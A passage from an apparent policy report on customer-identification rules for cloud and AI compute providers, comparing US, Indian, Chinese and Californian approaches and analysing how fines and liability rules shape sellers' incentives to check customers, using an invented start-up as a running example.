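| They performed at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations | Yes, by calculation |
| The chips worked together as one cluster | Probably, from network traffic |
| They were training a model | With a known error rate, if it has tested a classifier on similar clusters |
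| The model recognises speech | No, unless Tamarind helps to prove it |
| The ultimate parent is in Shenzhen | Only with ownership papers, which the reseller is best placed to get |

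## Which laws tell cloud providers to identify their customers?

India and China require cloud providers to identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty in 2024 but never finalized the rule. The proposal still matters because any later US version would probably start from it and meet the same objections.

### Two orders and a proposal

President Trump signed the first order, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for an attack and moved on before investigators could trace them. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department had 180 days to do so, according to Steptoe, a law firm, but took three years.

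In the meantime, Egan and Heim proposed customer checks for a different purpose, to keep track of the most advanced AI. They suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the checks would affect only a handful of projects. Providers would report customers that matched the government's "high-risk" profile. Possible signs included funding from an unclear source, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than the leading models of the day needed. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time.

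President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make US providers report foreign customers who trained certain large models and ensure that their foreign resellers also verified customers. On 29 January 2024, the department combined this order and the earlier one in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

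The identity checks in this proposal had no computing threshold. A foreigner renting one small server would have needed a check, as would a company renting 10,000 chips. That makes sense for catching hackers, who often need very little computing power, but it also greatly increased the number of customers covered and caused much of the opposition.

### What a provider would have had to find out

Under the proposal, every US provider would write a "customer identification programme" suited to its size, products and risks. The department would largely let providers choose their own methods, as long as those methods gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew each customer's true identity.

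The provider would first sort its applicants. If a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the duties ended there. From everyone else, the provider had to collect at least:

- the customer's name and address, and where it would use the service from;
- for a company, where it was legally organised and who its beneficial owners were;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
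- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. The programme would also have to cover failed checks, including when to refuse a customer and when to allow restricted use while the provider kept trying to verify their identity. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

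The required information did not include the customer's purpose, which banks have to ask about. A provider that collected only the department's minimum would have no stated purpose to compare with what the machines were doing.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner much as the rule for banks does, as an individual who owns at least 25% of a customer or has "substantial control" over it. A firm in Shenzhen owns 80% of Tamarind, the invented start-up in Dublin, through a holding company. Suppose six investors own the Shenzhen firm in equal shares. Each would indirectly own about 13% of Tamarind, well below the threshold. The provider would have to look for whoever exercises substantial control, perhaps the Shenzhen firm's chief executive, and record that person's name and address.

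An address in Shenzhen would be a strong hint, but the provider would not have had to record the parent company, which is what matters for export controls. If the chief executive lived in Singapore, the file could even be misleading.

### Resellers

Tamarind rents from a reseller, which rents from a neocloud. If the reseller were American, the proposal would have given it the same duties as any other provider, though it could have adopted the neocloud's programme to save work. If the reseller were foreign and the neocloud American, the neocloud would have had to make sure that the reseller ran an equivalent programme, certify that programme every year, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request.

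If the neocloud received evidence that the reseller was not checking its customers, it had to act. Once it knew that the reseller had failed to fix the problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship. It could then no longer use its direct customer's respectability as an excuse. But the reseller would have kept Tamarind's ownership papers. The neocloud would have collected a description of the reseller's methods and a count of unverified accounts, and would not have learned from them that one of the verified customers had a parent in Shenzhen.

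None of this applied to a foreign provider renting out its own machines abroad, so the Japanese company that rented chips to Tencent would presumably have had no duties. The definition of a provider also did not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller.

Identifying a customer would not by itself have barred that customer either. Oracle could have verified ByteDance's identity and kept renting to it. To keep particular customers out, the Commerce Secretary would have had to use one of two "special measures". The first would restrict or prohibit accounts for people in a foreign country where many people misused American cloud services or sold them to those who did. The second would do the same for a particular foreign person or company. Each would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended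 it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. The measures therefore suited persistent offenders, such as a reseller that kept serving criminals, better than hackers who abandon a server within days.

### Fines and a reward

A provider that broke the rules could have faced a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

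Whether such penalties would make a provider check its customers depends mostly on how officials find violations. In the earlier model of a seller's decision, a customer with a $2 million margin pays about $3.3 million a year, so the largest civil penalty for skipping its check would be about $6.7 million. A thorough check costs the provider $67,600 per applicant, including lost business. Suppose officials discover a missing check only when a bad customer is exposed, 2% of applicants are bad, and one in 20 of those is exposed. Officials would then discover a missing check for one applicant in 1,000, and the expected penalty would be about $6,700 per applicant, a tenth of the cost of checking. If inspectors looked through ordinary customer files, the expected penalty would exceed the cost of checking once they found and fully penalised a missing check for slightly more than 1% of applicants.

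The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to inspect providers' customer identification programmes. Each year, providers would have reported how many foreign accounts they had been unable to verify and when they would close those accounts. If providers reported honestly, this information would have helped officials decide which providers to inspect.

The proposal would also have let a provider apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for preventing abuse. The department called this an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would have to look for warning signs such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, respond to them, supervise its resellers and involve senior management. The department would also consider whether it shared information with other companies through a consortium and cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement.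 An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign training runs. The department could withdraw the exemption at any time, which would have given the provider a reason to keep its programme up to date.

Industry liked this part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good cybersecurity practices would be more effective than identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* argues for a consortium and notes that hackers open and abandon accounts quickly, and that layers of resellers hide them further. A provider that monitors its machines can detect an attack even if the attacker used a perfect false identity.

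However, the exemption would have removed the part of the rule that is useful for export control. A provider with an excellent abuse-prevention programme would have no reason to flag Tamarind, which does not attack anyone. The government could offer a similar exemption for other achievements, such as reliably tracing the parent companies of large customers, but the department designed this one around hacking.

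### What would it have cost?

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. That averages about $10,800 per company a year at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. For the low estimate, the department assumed that 25 core providers sell everything directly. For the high one, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though it conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. It expected each identity check to take 20 minutes on average. It lacked the data to calculate the rule's benefits.

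The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, thought these estimates were far too low. It compared the department's figure of $39 per check with a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

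The bank figures are a poor guide to the average cloud account. They come from Fenergo, a company that sells software for customer checks, and a full bank review involves much more than verifying a name and address. But 20 minutes also seems too little to check a company with several layers of foreign owners. The cost matters most for small accounts. A $500 check would take a quarter of the $2,000 yearly margin on a self-serve account, while a $4,500 check would add about 0.04% to Tamarind's $11.6 million bill.

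The number of checks could also have been much larger than the department expected. The department defined the covered services as those on which customers can run software that is not "predefined", and said these included proxy services and networks that store copies of websites close to their visitors. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that the definition would also cover blogging platforms and ordinary online storage. That reading may be too pessimistic, but a small provider facing criminal penalties would have had good reason to be cautious.

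Egan and Heim's threshold would solve most of this problem, since a few dozen companies renting thousands of chips can afford an investigation and the rule wouldn't affect bloggers. But it would do almost nothing about the hackers the 2021 order was meant to stop.

The coalition proposed safe harbours, conditions under which the department would accept that a provider had complied. Cheap services for individuals and small businesses would be exempt. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address or certified that it was American. A provider could meet the duty to identify a foreign company's owners by asking the company in good faith at least twice around sign-up and again every year.

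These rules would be cheap to follow but easy to get around. A foreign hacker can rent an American internet address for a few dollars a month, and Tamarind could keep its account by ignoring a couple of emails a year.

### Would it have caught anyone?

Opponents also argued that serious attackers would get past the checks. They relied heavily on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security. In a passage quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, NSTAC expected the hackers who most worry the government, including those working for other states, to evade the checks easily. NSTAC also expected the market for stolen identities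 to grow. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's goal but also argued that its methods would be ineffective.

The prediction is plausible for small accounts. Charles Parks, the cryptocurrency miner, got past two large cloud companies. But NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs, so its prediction was a judgement. Its members are mostly executives of technology and telecommunications companies, some of which would have had to pay for the checks.

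Its argument is weaker for large rentals. A stolen card that can pay for a server for a weekend can't pay for 10,000 chips for a year, and a seller negotiating such a contract has months to ask questions. A well-funded customer can still hide behind a shell company, but a record of its false statements would help investigators and could help prosecutors show that it acted deliberately.

### Privacy, lost customers and legal authority

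A provider has to learn something about every customer to find out which ones are foreign. This was the main complaint in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) by the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group. It warned that thousands of companies would hold names, addresses and payment details that hackers could steal. The department did not require full verification of Americans, but a provider had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, so some Americans would have had to prove that they were.

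The Consumer Choice Center added that the police can already get customer records with a warrant. But a warrant can only produce records that exist, and the department acted partly because foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities at all.

CDT, a digital rights group, made a more limited criticism in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It supported the goal but wanted providers to collect less information and keep it for less time. It warned that the record-keeping might conflict with European data protection law, and that reports on foreign training runs might force providers to disclose information that a US privacy statute protects. A threshold would also help here, because a company renting thousands of chips has less claim to anonymity than a dissident renting a small server to get around censorship.

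Foreign customers could also avoid the checks by buying elsewhere. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected business customers especially to do this, because they would otherwise have to disclose sensitive information about their owners and keep it up to date. The Record reported that NSTAC thought Chinese cloud companies could benefit substantially. In the earlier model, losing customers this way could more than double a provider's cost of checking.

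Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at CSET, saw the same gap but drew a different conclusion. They called the identity checks an important step and wanted the department to proceed with them, settling the details with providers to keep costs down. But they recommended delaying the monitoring of AI models until allies had adopted matching rules, because developers might otherwise move to foreign providers. They also wanted the department to explain more clearly which risks the monitoring was meant to address.

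Their distinction seems sensible, although they didn't estimate how many customers would leave over either duty. A customer can complete an identity check once and then mostly forget about it, but reports on its training runs could reveal plans it wants to keep from competitors. Chips were so scarce in late 2026 that few customers could have left an American provider over paperwork, but providers would lose that protection if the shortage ended.

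The last objections were legal. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the act does not cover sales by American providers to American customers, and that providers would have to check American customers to find the foreign ones. It also cited the act's exception for exchanging information across borders. The Consumer Choice Center raised constitutional objections, mainly to providers notifying law enforcement without a court order. No court ruled on these objections, because the rule never took effect. Congress could remove the doubt about the emergency powers act by passing its own law, though that law would still have to comply with the Constitution.

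### After January 2025

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's 2023 order, which removed the instructions on training runs and foreign resellers. He left in place his own 2021 order, which contains the instruction to propose identity checks. BIS has continued to describe that instruction on its website.

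Two AI policy databases show no further progress on the Commerce Department's proposed rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records nothing after the consultation ended. The proposal therefore seems dormant, and because it never took effect, there is no compliance to measure.

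The export rule of November 2026 instead requires licences for chips that go to certain data centres, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026) expects it to make suppliers ask about their customers' customers as well.

### India, China and California

The table compares the American proposal with two sets of rules in force and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

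| | Customers covered | Must the provider ask about owners? | Must it ask the purpose? | Would it reveal Tamarind's parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | All foreign customers | Yes, individuals with 25% or substantial control | No | Perhaps, through the people behind it |
| India, 2022 | All | Yes | Yes | Probably, if Tamarind answers honestly |
| China, 2017 and 2022 | All | No | No | No |
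| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those renting enough to train a very large model | No | Yes | No, and Tamarind is too small |

In April 2022, India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) directed data centres, cloud companies, sellers of virtual servers and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, to identify their customers. These companies must record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, the internet addresses they use, their purpose in using the service and their "ownership pattern", and keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

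As written, the Indian rule comes closer than the American proposal to what export control needs. An Indian neocloud would have to ask Tamarind who owns it, even if no single person held 25%. But CERT-In requires providers to validate only names and contact details, so a provider could record Tamarind's answer about its owners without checking it. CERT-In also does not specify how far up a chain of companies the provider must look.

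ExpressVPN announced in June 2022 that it would remove its servers from India in response to the rule, and Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN did the same that year. ExpressVPN continued to offer customers Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, so the rule did not end the service it was meant to make traceable.

Companies that rent out AI chips are less likely than VPN companies to leave a country that requires customer records. A VPN company sells privacy, so keeping records of its users damages its product. It can also move a few servers in days, whereas a large AI data centre depends on land and power contracts that tie it to one place. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stayed in India. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether they record their customers' ownership properly than to see whether a VPN company has left.

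China's rules are mainly meant to trace people. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before giving them internet access, registering their domain names or letting them publish online. A law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, explicitly extends this duty to cloud services and server hosting. Providers must refuse customers who do not comply. Large Chinese cloud providers build the check into account registration, so basic compliance is routine.

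Real-name rules have also created demand for accounts registered in other people's names. In October 2020 the Chinese government began a national campaign against the trade in phone cards and bank accounts registered to real people and sold to fraudsters. This trade supports NSTAC's warning about identity fraud, at least for cheap accounts that one person can open in minutes, but it is weaker evidence about contracts for thousands of chips.

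California's legislature took an approach much closer to Egan and Heim's. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, included a section on companies that operate computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, meaning more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
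- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

An operator that failed to do so could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The first fine is less than the cost of one thorough check in the earlier model and a very small fraction of a contract worth over $100 million.

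The definition of a cluster also left a gap because it included only those capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about 50,000 at 8-bit. A provider with 40,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under 90 days, could have hosted the training of a covered model without having to identify the customer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The small training runs behind many of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that his objection to the threshold had merit, but they don't weaken the other reasons to identify large customers. The state's next law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, placed duties on developers and left out the vetoed bill's section on computing clusters.

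### Europe, Singapore and Malaysia

European, Singaporean and Malaysian measures on data centres have mostly dealt with the security of the centres or the movement of chips. Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, companies that register domain names must verify who is registering them, but cloud companies mainly have to protect their own systems and report incidents. The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the developers, wherever they rent their chips. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended security duties to data centres but did not require them to identify the people using the machines.

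Singapore's February 2025 guidelines for cloud companies and data centres are voluntary and deal with outages and cyberattacks. Malaysia responded directly to concerns about AI chips, and since July 2025 has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. A Malaysian data centre does not need that permit to rent chips it keeps in Malaysia to a company in Shenzhen.

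## How does liability change what a seller wants to know?

A duty to check customers works only if ignoring it costs a provider more than obeying it. In the earlier model of a seller's decision, a thorough check costs the provider $67,600 per applicant, including lost business, and the provider pays nothing for the harm its bad customers do. Now suppose that for each bad customer the provider serves, the government fines it F with probability q.

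A check catches a share d (70%) of the bad applicants, who are a share b (2%) of the total, so it saves the provider dbqF in expected fines. Checking pays when

dbqF > $67,600, which means qF > about $4.8 million.

If officials catch one bad customer in 20, the break-even fine is about $97 million, the same amount as for a loss of government contracts.

A fine equal to the harm would be far too small. Each bad customer in the model does $20 million of damage, but a 5% chance of a $20 million fine costs the provider only $1 million on average. The standard solution in the economics of law is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, which here gives a fine of $20 million ÷ 0.05 = $400 million. The provider's expected fine then equals the victims' losses. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) applies this formula to companies whose employees break the law.

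### Why fine the seller?

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) named this kind of penalty gatekeeper liability. It falls on private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An accountant can refuse to sign a fraudulent company's accounts, and a compute provider can refuse to rent out its chips.

Punishing only the wrongdoers isn't enough when they can't pay, as with a shell company set up for one rental. Kraakman (1998) writes in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that it also matters whether the gatekeeper has more money and expertise than the wrongdoer, and how easily the wrongdoer can avoid an honest gatekeeper by going to another one. Compute providers, at least large ones, do well on the first point. But avoiding an honest provider is easy, because there are more than 100 neoclouds and a customer needs only one careless seller, so liability has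 to reach nearly all of them.

Tuch (2017) adds in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend on their clients for money, and that gaps can open when several work on the same deal. Tamarind, the invented Dublin start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, has a reseller, a neocloud and a landlord, and each could assume that another had looked into Tamarind's owners.

### Four rules for deciding who pays

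The law also has to decide when a seller is liable. There are four main possibilities:

- **Strict liability:** the seller pays whenever it has served a bad customer, however careful it was.
- **Negligence:** the seller pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.
- **Knowledge:** the seller pays only if it knew the customer was bad.
- **Presumed knowledge:** the law treats a seller that did not ask as if it had known.

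The table shows how each rule affects the provider in the model, with a $400 million fine and a 5% chance of detection. It assumes that the provider turns away every bad customer it identifies and that the thorough check counts as reasonable care.

| Rule | Expected fine per applicant without checks | Expected fine with checks | Gain from checking, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $120,000 | $212,400 |
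| Negligence | $400,000 | $0 | $332,400 |
| Knowledge | $0 | $0 | −$67,600 |
| Presumed knowledge | $400,000 | $0 | $332,400 |

Under the knowledge rule, a provider that never checks its customers pays nothing, even if the fine is $400 billion. Raising the fine can even discourage checking. Suppose that half of the bad customers who pass a check leave something in the file, such as an odd remark about an office abroad, that a court later accepts as proof of knowledge. A provider that checks then expects $60,000 in fines per applicant, plus the cost of checking, while a rival that doesn't check expects no fines.

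US export law is stricter than a rule based only on knowledge, because it also covers wilful avoidance of the facts. This catches a salesperson who suspects a customer and decides not to look. It is harder to use against a company that has never asked about owners on its sign-up form, because its staff may never have suspected anything. A presumption closes this gap, and the US rule of November 2026 contains one for some chip sales.

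Under strict liability, the provider pays for the harm, so it gains exactly what society gains from the check, $212,400. A court also doesn't have to decide which checks a sensible provider would have run. Arlen and Kraakman consider this a major advantage, since a company usually knows more than a judge about which precautions work. Strict liability also makes a provider raise its prices or close its anonymous accounts if they cause a lot of damage, whereas a provider that can escape liability by being careful will offer too many of these accounts.

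A negligence rule needs a smaller fine, about $68 million at a 5% chance of detection, because a provider that checks doesn't have to pay even for the bad customers it misses. If courts fined a provider that didn't check only for the bad customers a check would have caught, the figure would go back up to $97 million. But a provider under a negligence rule cares about satisfying the court. In the earlier example of a provider that can check only its reseller, a check costs $41,600 per applicant and saves outsiders only $20,000. If a court accepted that check as reasonable care, the provider would run it to avoid $400,000 in expected fines, and nearly all the bad customers would still get their chips.

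A rule that presumes knowledge has the same weakness if a seller can escape the presumption just by asking. Imagine a ban on renting any advanced chips to a company with a parent in China. Tamarind's reseller might send a form with a line for "ultimate owner", receive the name of the holding company in the British Virgin Islands and file it. Under strict liability, the reseller would still have to pay. Under negligence, the outcome would depend on whether a reasonable reseller would have looked behind the holding company. Under a presumption of knowledge, it would depend on whether sending the form counted as asking.

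### When a careful seller is easier to catch

A check produces records that help investigators. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed how this affects companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. As Kraakman explains the argument, monitoring lowers a company's expected penalties by preventing some crimes, but raises them by making it more likely that the authorities will hold the company liable for the rest. If the second effect is large enough, the company will monitor too little or not at all.

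The same could happen to a compute provider. Suppose that a provider with a full file on every customer has a 20% chance of a fine for each bad customer it misses, because investigators can easily trace an attack back to its machines, while a provider without files still has a 5% chance. With the fine at $400 million:

- without checks, it expects to pay 0.02 × 0.05 × $400 million = $400,000 per applicant;
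- with checks, it expects to pay 0.006 × 0.20 × $400 million = $480,000, plus the $67,600 cost of checking.

In this example, checking keeps out 70% of bad customers but leaves the provider $147,600 worse off per applicant than if it hadn't checked. Doubling the fine would widen the gap to $227,600. Because the records raise the chance of a fine, checking saves the provider money only if that chance stays below about 14%.

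The size of this effect in compute rental is unknown. Providers already keep billing records, which might be enough to connect them with an attack. If so, an ownership file would add little risk.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two kinds of precaution by whether they raise the company's own chance of being punished. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder without changing that chance, and strict liability encourages them well. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, increase it, so companies need a specific duty to carry them out. For a provider, refusing an applicant at sign-up is mostly prevention, while monitoring an account for a year and keeping the logs is policing.

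A provider has especially little reason to investigate after harm has occurred, because it can mainly expect to find evidence against itself. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees understand this and may not believe a company's threats to investigate. A bad customer could reason the same way about its provider.

Their theory is about employees, whom a company can supervise, promote and dismiss. A provider has much less control over its customers, but its main tool, cutting off service, works much like the threat of dismissal.

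### A discount for sellers that check

Arlen and Kraakman favour combining strict liability with a duty to monitor, investigate and report. Every company pays when wrongdoing occurs, but one that has met the duty pays much less. That lower penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection.

In the example, records raise the probability of detection to 20%, so a provider that checked should pay $20 million ÷ 0.20 = $100 million, and one that did not should pay $400 million. A provider that checks now expects to pay $120,000 in fines per applicant, or $187,600 including the cost of checking, compared with $400,000 for one that doesn't. The gain from checking is again $212,400, the same as society's.

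The United States has had a system of this general type since 1991, when its corporate sentencing guidelines began to reduce fines for companies with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the guidelines did not give companies enough reason to monitor themselves and report what they found.

The discount can also be too easy to earn. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show in a theoretical model that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase total harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable. For example, a provider might spend $1,000 per applicant on a programme that catches nobody and leaves no useful records. If this earned it the reduced fine of $100 million, it would expect to pay $100,000 per applicant in fines. Its total cost would be $101,000, well below the $187,600 for the provider that really checked.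 A discount therefore works only if officials can tell whether a programme really checks applicants or exists only on paper.

### Sellers too small to pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Steven Shavell and other economists, whose work Kraakman reviews, have used this to explain why people with few assets take too little care. The argument usually concerns employees, and the solution is to make their employer pay. But a small neocloud may also be too poor to pay the damages.

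Suppose a neocloud owns $500 million of chips and has borrowed $470 million to buy them, so its owners have $30 million at stake. A fine of either $97 million or $400 million would bankrupt the company, and the owners would lose the same $30 million. With a 5% chance of detection, their expected loss is $1.5 million per bad customer, well below the $4.8 million that makes checking worthwhile. The owners might even prefer a risky customer that keeps the company in business for another year.

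Raising the chance of detection helps here when a bigger fine can't. With a 16% chance of detection, even a $30 million loss is enough. A negligence rule also helps, because a 11% chance is then enough. Arlen and Kraakman note that a duty-based rule may do better than strict liability when a company might be insolvent.

The government could also make a neocloud post a bond, which it would forfeit if caught serving a bad customer. At a 5% chance of detection, the bond would have to be about $97 million, which a company worth $30 million could hardly raise. At 20%, it would be about $24 million. A bank that guaranteed the bond would be risking its own money, so it would probably want to see how the neocloud checks its customers before agreeing. Some small but honest neoclouds would fail to find a guarantor, which would leave more of the market to the hyperscalers.

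Compulsory insurance would spread the cost, but it could also remove the incentive to check applicants. An insurer covering the $400 million fine under strict liability would expect to pay $400,000 for each unchecked applicant and $120,000 for each checked one. If its premiums reflected this $280,000 difference, the neocloud would save money by checking. If it charged every neocloud the same, a neocloud could stop checking and let the insurer pay. Insurers may also refuse to cover fines for deliberate violations, the kind governments most want to deter.

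Another possibility is to make managers personally liable. Kraakman regards this mainly as a safeguard for when a company has too little money to pay damages, since a well-funded company will usually insure its managers or pay on their behalf. Few managers could pay even $10 million, but they may care a lot about losing their savings and careers, which they would otherwise keep if the company went bankrupt.

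### Gun shops under surveillance

Some evidence suggests that sellers become more careful when the authorities test them. Webster (2003) reports that Chicago police sent undercover buyers to gun shops in November 1998. Many of the dozen dealers who had sold the most guns later used in crimes made blatantly illegal sales to these buyers. Federal agents then investigated the dealers, and prosecutors charged several of them.

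Gun shops, like compute providers, profit from the sale while the harm falls on strangers. About 1% of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes, so a few careless or dishonest sellers can supply much of the illegal market.

*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (2006) examined stings and lawsuits against dealers in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana. It counted guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of a shop selling them, since a short interval suggests the buyer was acting for a criminal. It then looked for a break in the trend when the stings took place, and for similar breaks in cities without stings.

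In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). In Detroit, it fell gradually. Gary had no significant change, and the comparison cities had none that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit.

The Chicago result is large and hard to explain by a national trend. Its cause is less clear, because the stings, the lawsuits and the publicity happened at about the same time. The study also measured only new guns, so it would have missed any switch by criminals to older ones. It found no effect in Gary, which suggests that the same result may not occur everywhere.

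The stings probably worked largely by increasing q, the chance of catching a seller with a bad customer, because police didn't have to wait for someone to fire a gun and then trace it back to the shop. If testers or inspectors could raise that chance from 5% to 50% for compute providers, the fine needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from about $97 million to less than $10 million. Officials could test self-serve accounts fairly cheaply. They would find it harder to imitate a well-funded customer with convincing company papers, and a provider fooled by such a customer may have been perfectly careful.

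### A bank that capped its spending on checks

Banks have faced large penalties for poor customer checks for years, yet some still neglected the checks. On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the rules requiring a proper anti-money-laundering programme and accurate reports of cash transactions. Fortune (2024) puts the combined penalties at $3.1 billion. The Justice Department's share, $1.89 billion, was its largest penalty ever under the Bank Secrecy Act.

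TD Bank failed to update its programme for known risks between January 2014 and October 2023, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Senior executives prioritised what the bank called its "flat cost paradigm". Under this rule, the budget could not rise from year to year, even though profits and risks were growing (NJBIZ, *Feds, TD Bank reach $3B resolution in money laundering case*).

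Some employees knew something was wrong. One manager emailed another about a large laundering scheme: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Authorities say the scheme helped speed up the flow of fentanyl into the country.

A cap on compliance spending lets executives avoid learning about customers without ever deciding to ignore a particular one. A neocloud whose revenue doubles every year could do the same by keeping its compliance team at two people. A rule that based liability only on knowledge would handle this badly, because the people who set the budget may know nothing about the customers their overworked staff never examined. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to have a working anti-money-laundering programme, so prosecutors could treat the neglect itself as an offence.

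The case also shows how delay weakens a penalty. An executive in 2014 who discounted future costs at 10% a year would have valued a $3.1 billion penalty in 2024 at about $1.2 billion. If the executive also saw only a one in ten chance of the penalty, the expected cost would have been about $120 million. Someone else might also have been in charge by the time the bank had to pay. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and its managers.

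Besides the fines, the plea agreement limited the bank's assets and its ability to expand, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea*. A limit on growth might deter a neocloud more than a fine would, since neoclouds borrow heavily expecting to grow.

### Fines for breaking export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps civil fines at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also revoke a company's right to export.

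These limits look low compared with the model's figures. Under the 2024 proposal, which had similar limits, the largest civil fine for serving the model's customer was about $6.7 million. With a fine of that size, checking would pay only if officials caught at least about 72% of bad customers. Even a provider that already knew a customer was bad would still profit from serving it unless the chance of a fine was above 30%, because the customer brings in $2 million of margin. This comparison leaves out prison, lost export rights, and the possibility that one rental involves several violations, each with its own fine.

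The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in a 2026 report that the "tight statutory caps" on civil fines are one reason exporters do too little due diligence. It wants Congress to raise civil and criminal penalties. The committee did not measure how much more due diligence exporters would do if fines were higher, but its argument fits the model.

Its main example of a penalty is the 2025 settlement of more than $140 million with Cadence Design Systems, which exports chip-design software. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy over exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on BIS's Entity List. The software went through front organisations, but having a different name on the order did not by itself protect Cadence, because what the company had reason to know also counted.

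The case of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is closer to the problem of a deceived seller. The company made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products. The components ended up with Huawei, which the US had placed under strict export restrictions in 2020. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC has faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. A seller with that much at stake has good reason to ask what a customer plans to do with so many components, even if the customer's paperwork is in order.

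In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The three allegedly used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors. If the charges are true, they knew what they were doing, so a rule that made sellers ask more questions would have had little effect on them. A higher chance of detection would have been a stronger deterrent.

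The committee also proposes that chief executives should personally certify, when their company applies for a high-risk export licence, that it has done reasonable due diligence. They would be liable for knowing or reckless false statements. This could discourage executives from staying ignorant, because one who signs without asking anyone has arguably been reckless. The proposal would not affect sales for which nobody applies for a licence.

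### Lawful customers who lose service

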